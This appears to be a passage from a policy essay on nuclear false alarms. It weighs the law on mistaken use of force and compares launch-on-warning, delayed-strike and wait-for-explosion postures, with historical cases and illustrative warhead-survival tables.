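Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked two American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crew apparently mistook the airliner for an American missile. The BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* accepts that the tension helps to explain the error, but maintains that the aircraft was never an imminent threat, whatever the crew believed. A 2020 Euronews commentary puts more weight on whether Iran took enough precautions to verify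 its target. Only the second approach considers how carefully people tried to establish the facts.

National criminal law mostly favours the reasonable-mistake rule. Latvia's criminal code, in an extract published as CJAD's *Mistake of fact*, treats mistaken defenders as acting in self-defence only if the circumstances suggested a real assault and they neither could nor should have known they were mistaken. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* reports that most common-law countries also require the mistake to be reasonable. Lawyers there disagree about whether a reasonable mistake *justifies* the force, so the defender did nothing wrong, or only *excuses* it, so the act was wrong but the defender is not to blame. The paper argues that it justifies the force, because the reasonable appearance of an attack gives someone a right to respond.

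That view is hard to accept for a nuclear false alarm. A person who seems to be drawing a gun has usually done something to create that impression. In June 1980 the appearance of an attack came from a faulty computer chip in Colorado, and nobody in the Soviet Union had done anything to cause it. It would be strange if the chip's failure gave the United States a right to kill people in Moscow. It seems more plausible that a president who launched after making every possible check would be excused, though the launch itself would still be wrong.

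International law may be stricter about mistakes by countries than mistakes by individuals. RMLNLU Law Review finds that a mistake can remove the intent needed to convict a soldier of a crime, but treats a country's responsibility for wrongly resorting to force as a separate matter. According to CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a country that takes countermeasures (peaceful but otherwise unlawful responses to another country's wrongdoing) does so at its own risk and may be responsible if it has misjudged the situation. It would be odd to treat a mistaken nuclear strike more leniently than a mistaken trade embargo.

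Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's rule against hindsight seems to protect a country that acted reasonably. But they apply it to a "victim State" that later learns it used force unnecessarily, which suggests they have a real attack in mind. It is less clear whether the rule extends to a country that nobody attacked. Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, says the implications of such mistakes are not yet fully mapped.

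The law should probably treat the leader and the country separately. A leader who took every practicable step to check a warning might escape criminal punishment, while the country remained responsible for the harm. A leader who did not check should have no excuse, because if sincere belief were enough, leaders would be legally safer knowing less. Hathaway and Khan (2024) support both parts of this view in *"Mistakes" in War*. They find significant evidence that some supposed mistakes are criminally culpable, and argue that the law also makes countries responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

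The law is more likely to influence a launch decision through the procedures and briefing requirements that officials write beforehand than through the threat of a trial. Few presidents would think about a later trial while missiles seemed to be approaching, and after a nuclear war there might be no court to hold one. Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* proposes that countries agree on a code for nuclear command systems, covering both the relevant law and good practice, to prevent wrongful launches. Hayes suggests that nuclear-armed countries begin by sharing their warning procedures, as a minimum step towards meeting a legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. A useful first rule for such a code would forbid anyone to recommend a launch to a leader without reporting what each working sensor shows.

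## Whether to wait for a nuclear explosion before launching

A country could prevent nearly every war that false sensor data might cause by refusing to launch until a nuclear weapon had exploded, because test data can make 2,000 missiles appear on a screen but cannot cause a nuclear explosion. In a real attack, however, a country that waits may lose missiles, command posts or its leaders before it responds.

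| Policy | Evidence needed before missiles leave | Main risk in a false alarm | Main risk in a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensor reports | A nuclear war | The president runs out of time to give the order |
| Decide under attack | Sensor reports, then no cancellation for a few hours | The cancellation fails to arrive | Most silo-based missiles do not survive |
| Launch after a confirmed explosion | A nuclear explosion and evidence of who caused it | Very small, unless there is an accidental explosion | The first explosions kill the people who could respond |
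| Riding out the attack | An assessment made after the attack has ended | Close to none | Too few weapons or communications links survive |

Launching after the first explosion differs from riding out the attack because a submarine's missile could hit Washington several minutes before the land-based missiles reached the silos. The United States might still get some missiles out of their silos in those minutes, but it would not try to if it were riding out the attack.

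### Critics inside the US government

American officials have argued about launching on warning since before the United States was able to do it. The National Security Archive (2019) has published many of the records. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. A National Security Council study from the same period expressed doubt that US doctrine would allow anyone to launch missiles that could not be recalled "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system".

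Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to make sure that enough survived. In 1968, Air Force planners called launching on warning the best military answer to one threat, Soviet warheads exploding above the silos to stop American missiles from leaving, but they thought it was politically unacceptable.

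Some later critics were hawks. Paul Nitze, who worried a great deal about Soviet missiles, said in 1970 that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he also thought the United States might be forced into it if its silos became vulnerable. A 1978 Pentagon study found that being able to launch under attack might deter the Soviet Union but was not a viable way to preserve the missile force. According to the study, a president could decide within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

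The war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979 nevertheless included an option to launch the silo-based missiles under attack. Two days later, the Mount Hebo alarm put William Odom on a threat assessment conference. That autumn Odom advised Brzezinski to have the option cancelled, for three reasons:

- The warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack.
- Many of the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.
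- If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first could destroy the warheads arriving in the second.

The memo probably never got past Brzezinski's desk, and in the 1980s planners extended the option to bombers and submarines.

Odom's first objection is weaker today because the sensors are better. It was also somewhat unfair at the time, since working satellites and radars helped officers reject the false alarm at NORAD a few weeks later. The other two objections would apply even if a warning were true.

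### Ordering a strike but delaying it

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes a compromise called "decide under attack". A president who was unsure about a warning could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that had already taken off, and any silo-based missiles that survived. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived could change it in light of what had happened.

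This removes much of the pressure to decide at once, because the president's death would no longer prevent retaliation. But once the president has given the order, the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, so for those few hours the president is on the loop rather than in the loop.

Winnefeld accepts that a false alarm could still cause a war, but only if the president gave an order and then either the whole command system was lost in peacetime or the president was incapacitated with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely.

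The safety of the delay also depends on how readily presidents would use it. Suppose a president would order an immediate launch in 20% of convincing false alarms but a delayed one in 90%, because a delayed order seems safer. If one cancellation in 100 failed, 0.9% of these alarms would end in war instead of 20%. The delayed option would be more dangerous only if more than about 22% of cancellations failed.

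A more serious weakness is that Winnefeld would still let a president launch immediately if there were certainty about the attack. The most dangerous false alarm is one that makes everybody certain, and an optional delay helps only a president who has doubts.

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) propose that the United States replace its posture of launch under attack with one of delay. They worry particularly about planted false data, which they expect terrorists to use to fake attacks and nuclear-armed enemies to use to hide real ones. They think merely having the option to launch quickly encourages leaders to trust a warning too much.

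They concede that a deceiver might fool several systems at once, wait for the president to order a delayed strike, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that because there would have been no real attack to damage the other communications channels, staff would have hours to find one that worked. This is reasonable, but it would be wise to test how reliably a cancellation reaches a submarine before depending on it.

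If the president survives, waiting achieves everything that a delayed order does, without the risk that a cancellation fails. The delayed order is therefore useful mainly because it allows retaliation if the president is killed. Dumbacher expects the military to resist it because it could weaken deterrence and make it harder to assure allies, who might see a delay as reluctance to respond.

### The case for being able to launch quickly

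Defenders of prompt launch start from the fact that the silos' locations are known. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* counts 450 silos, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need 900. An attack that large might seem worthwhile if it destroyed most of the missiles, but it would achieve much less if the silos were empty when the warheads arrived. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that this possibility would make attacking the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, and he later supported the launch option as defense secretary.

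Their second concern is that an attacker might kill the president or destroy the communications needed to order retaliation. An enemy who expected the United States to wait might be tempted to strike in the hope that no organised response would follow.

The option to launch on warning may be useful simply because an enemy cannot rule it out, so its defenders do not need to claim that a president should use it. In 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. President Reagan later issued a directive saying that Soviet planners must face "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond to a warning. In a 1975 study, the research organisation RAND recommended developing the ability to launch under attack without openly declaring it as a policy. RAND also argued that preserving the silo-based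 missiles was not important enough to require such a launch.

The same reasoning counts against taking missiles off alert so that they need hours or days to prepare. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) warns that this could give an adversary more reason to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a threat. If both countries had disabled their missiles, each might rush to restore them in a crisis for fear that the other would finish first. This argument supports keeping missiles ready but does not support launching them on a warning, because a president could leave them on alert and privately resolve to wait for a nuclear explosion.

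That combination would preserve much of the deterrence and reduce the risk without eliminating it. Crews would still rehearse a quick launch and commanders would still brief the president under a deadline, so a president who had resolved to wait might launch anyway. A successor might never have resolved to wait.

The threat can also make an enemy more nervous. The Arms Control Association argues that American plans to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces encourage Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. An American policy of launching faster might therefore deter a deliberate attack but make a mistaken Russian launch more likely.

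In *Prove It* (War on the Rocks, 2018), McDonnell objects that supporters of prompt launch have not compared these risks. The 2018 posture review called for forces that could launch promptly, partly to deter a surprise attack, but McDonnell argues that it asserted the danger of such an attack without demonstrating it. McDonnell doubts that any leader would risk a peacetime attack when American submarines could destroy the attacker's country in return.

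That argument is persuasive for a surprise attack in peacetime. It is less persuasive in a crisis, when an enemy might attack because it believed the United States was about to. But leaders are also most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so the risk of a mistaken launch rises along with the risk of a real attack.

### Submarines, successors and pre-delegation

The main reply to the defenders is that submarines at sea do not have to launch before the attack arrives. In Blair's timetable, their missiles leave only after the first Russian warheads explode, even though the president gives the order earlier. Bombers based in the United States would not fire for eight to twelve hours. Waiting for an explosion would therefore put the submarines and any bombers already airborne at very little disadvantage, as long as someone could still send them an order.

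Some silo-based missiles might survive too. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survived. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting. These results depend on how many warheads Russia used and how accurate they were.

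Defenders can answer that future sensors might make submarines easier to find. They can also answer that a hidden technical fault could disable a whole type of missile or warhead, which is why Winnefeld would keep the land-based missiles. These are good arguments for having several kinds of weapon, but a risk that might develop over decades does not justify launching within minutes today.

The harder problem is ensuring that someone can order a launch if the president cannot. *Pre-delegation* addresses this by authorising commanders in advance to give the order. It makes killing the president less useful to an enemy, but adds people who could start a war by mistake.

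A government can pre-delegate launch authority without permitting launch on a warning. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on Blair, Cold War instructions required senior commanders to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. A stricter rule could require confirmed nuclear explosions and a serious attempt to reach every successor. This rule would work only if the commanders and their communications survived.

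A 1981 Pentagon report described a scenario in which officials had just 3.5 minutes between the launch of the first submarine missile and the attack on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in time. The Reagan administration then spent heavily on improving the system, so the figure should not be applied to the present one. But the report supports better protection for command posts more than it supports launch on warning, which could not have worked in 3.5 minutes either.

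### What governments say they would do

The United States has said since 2022 that it does not rely on launching under attack, though it keeps the ability to do so. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), President Biden's guidance required the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack.

Saying that the United States "does not rely on" launching before a nuclear explosion does not rule out doing so. Reagan's directive had already said that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while keeping an option to launch under attack in the war plan. The 2022 review denies that the land-based missiles are on "hair trigger" alert, because they are subject to many layers of control. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Blair at length. He thought the system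 had a hair-trigger quality because so much of the decision followed a prepared script. The disagreement is partly over what "hair trigger" means, since locks that stop a crew from launching without an order do not give a president longer to decide whether to issue one.

The Trump administration may change the policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The 2018 review, from that term, stressed prompt launch, but Colby did not specifically address launch under attack. Public debate about the new strategy has concentrated on tactical weapons. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* that two senators urged the Pentagon in November to abandon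 them.

Less is known about Russia. Soviet planners considered striking first, launching on warning and riding out an attack, but at first their warning systems were too poor for a quick launch. Blair believed that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and Russian strategy, whereas Pavel Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia now has one, and its published policy allows for it, but neither shows how long a Russian president would wait in practice.

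China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for now it would largely have to ride out an attack before retaliating. If it adopted launch on warning, launching on a true warning might be consistent with that promise, but launching on a false one would break it, even if Chinese leaders thought they were retaliating.

### An explosion that kills the leadership

If US leaders wait for a nuclear explosion before launching, they will have no doubt that a weapon exploded, but that explosion could destroy Washington and kill the president, the vice president and most of the cabinet.

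Launch on warning might not help, because a missile from a nearby submarine could leave too little time for a decision, and a bomb hidden in a truck would give no warning. A delayed order would help only if the president had given it before the explosion.

The surviving successor might not know who was responsible. If satellites had tracked a missile from the Atlantic, there would be some evidence, though possibly not enough to identify which country's submarine had launched it. If the explosion came from a hidden bomb, there might be no evidence for days. The successor could wait for it if the country's own missile submarines were safe. If the explosion was the beginning of a larger attack, the country might lose most of its silo-based missiles by waiting, but firing them at the wrong country would be far worse.

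The 1978 Pentagon study identified part of what this case requires, a way to transfer authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure". In a crisis, that means keeping at least one successor well away from Washington, with working communications and some practice. Telling adversaries about the arrangement would also help, since killing the president is less tempting if somebody else can respond.

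### When the explosion itself is in doubt

A nuclear explosion could be an accident rather than an attack. McDonnell mentions an American bomber that crashed in Greenland and could have caused a nuclear explosion at a US base. The crash happened in 1968, and the base was close to one of the main missile-warning radars. An accident could therefore have caused a nuclear explosion and silenced a radar at the same moment, as the start of a Soviet attack might have done.

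People can disagree even about whether an explosion happened. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, and all of them had been nuclear explosions.

A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors had differed in an unusual way, and the panel thought the sensors might have detected sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid that had hit the satellite. Many intelligence analysts and weapons scientists instead suspected a secret test, most likely by Israel and perhaps with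 South African help. The US government has never publicly settled the question.

An explosion in Nebraska would be easier to confirm than the Vela flash. Nobody lived near the Vela flash, whereas an attack on American soil would leave witnesses, dead telephone lines, seismic signals and radioactive fallout. But the Vela case does show that one satellite's report isn't enough to confirm an explosion. If the only evidence of an explosion is a message on a screen, the president is still relying on sensor data, and a realistic simulation could include explosions as easily as missiles.

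A rule to wait for a nuclear explosion should therefore require evidence that does not pass through the warning computers, such as contact with people near the site. It could also require explosions in at least two distant places, to rule out a single accident as the cause. The second requirement would delay the response to a real attack on one city, but a government would want time to identify the attacker in that case anyway.

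### What has to survive

Whether waiting is acceptable depends mainly on how many weapons would survive and whether anyone could order their use. In an example with invented numbers, a country has 400 warheads in silos and 720 on submarines at sea, and an attack destroys 80% of the missiles still in their silos. The table shows how many warheads the country could still launch, assuming that a president who chose launch on warning or a delayed strike sent the order in time.

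| What happens in the attack | Launch on warning | Decide under attack | Waiting, then ordering a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and command survive | 1,120 | 800 | 800 |
| The attacker also destroys half the submarines | 760 | 440 | 440 |
| Submarines survive, but new orders reach only a tenth of the surviving weapons | 1,120 | 800 | 80 |

In the first case, waiting means losing 320 warheads and keeping 800. Someone who thinks 800 are enough for retaliation will see little benefit in launching early, so their launch threshold will be very high. Even if half the submarines are lost too, 440 warheads remain. Waiting looks much worse in the third case, where most of the weapons survive but nobody can order their launch. A delayed order would solve that problem, as would a successor or a commander with pre-delegated authority who could reach the submarines.

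The case for waiting is therefore strong for the United States, as long as its submarines stay hidden and its command system can survive the loss of Washington. The submarines seem fairly safe from detection at present. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the command system would survive, because the government keeps the details secret.

A country with fewer weapons at sea risks losing a larger share of its warheads by waiting. If it had only 90 warheads on submarines instead of 720, waiting would leave it with 170 of its 490 warheads, even if command survived. It could put more missiles on submarines or on trucks that are hard to find, or it could prepare to launch on warning. Launching on warning may well be cheaper, but it would expose every other country to the faults in its sensors.
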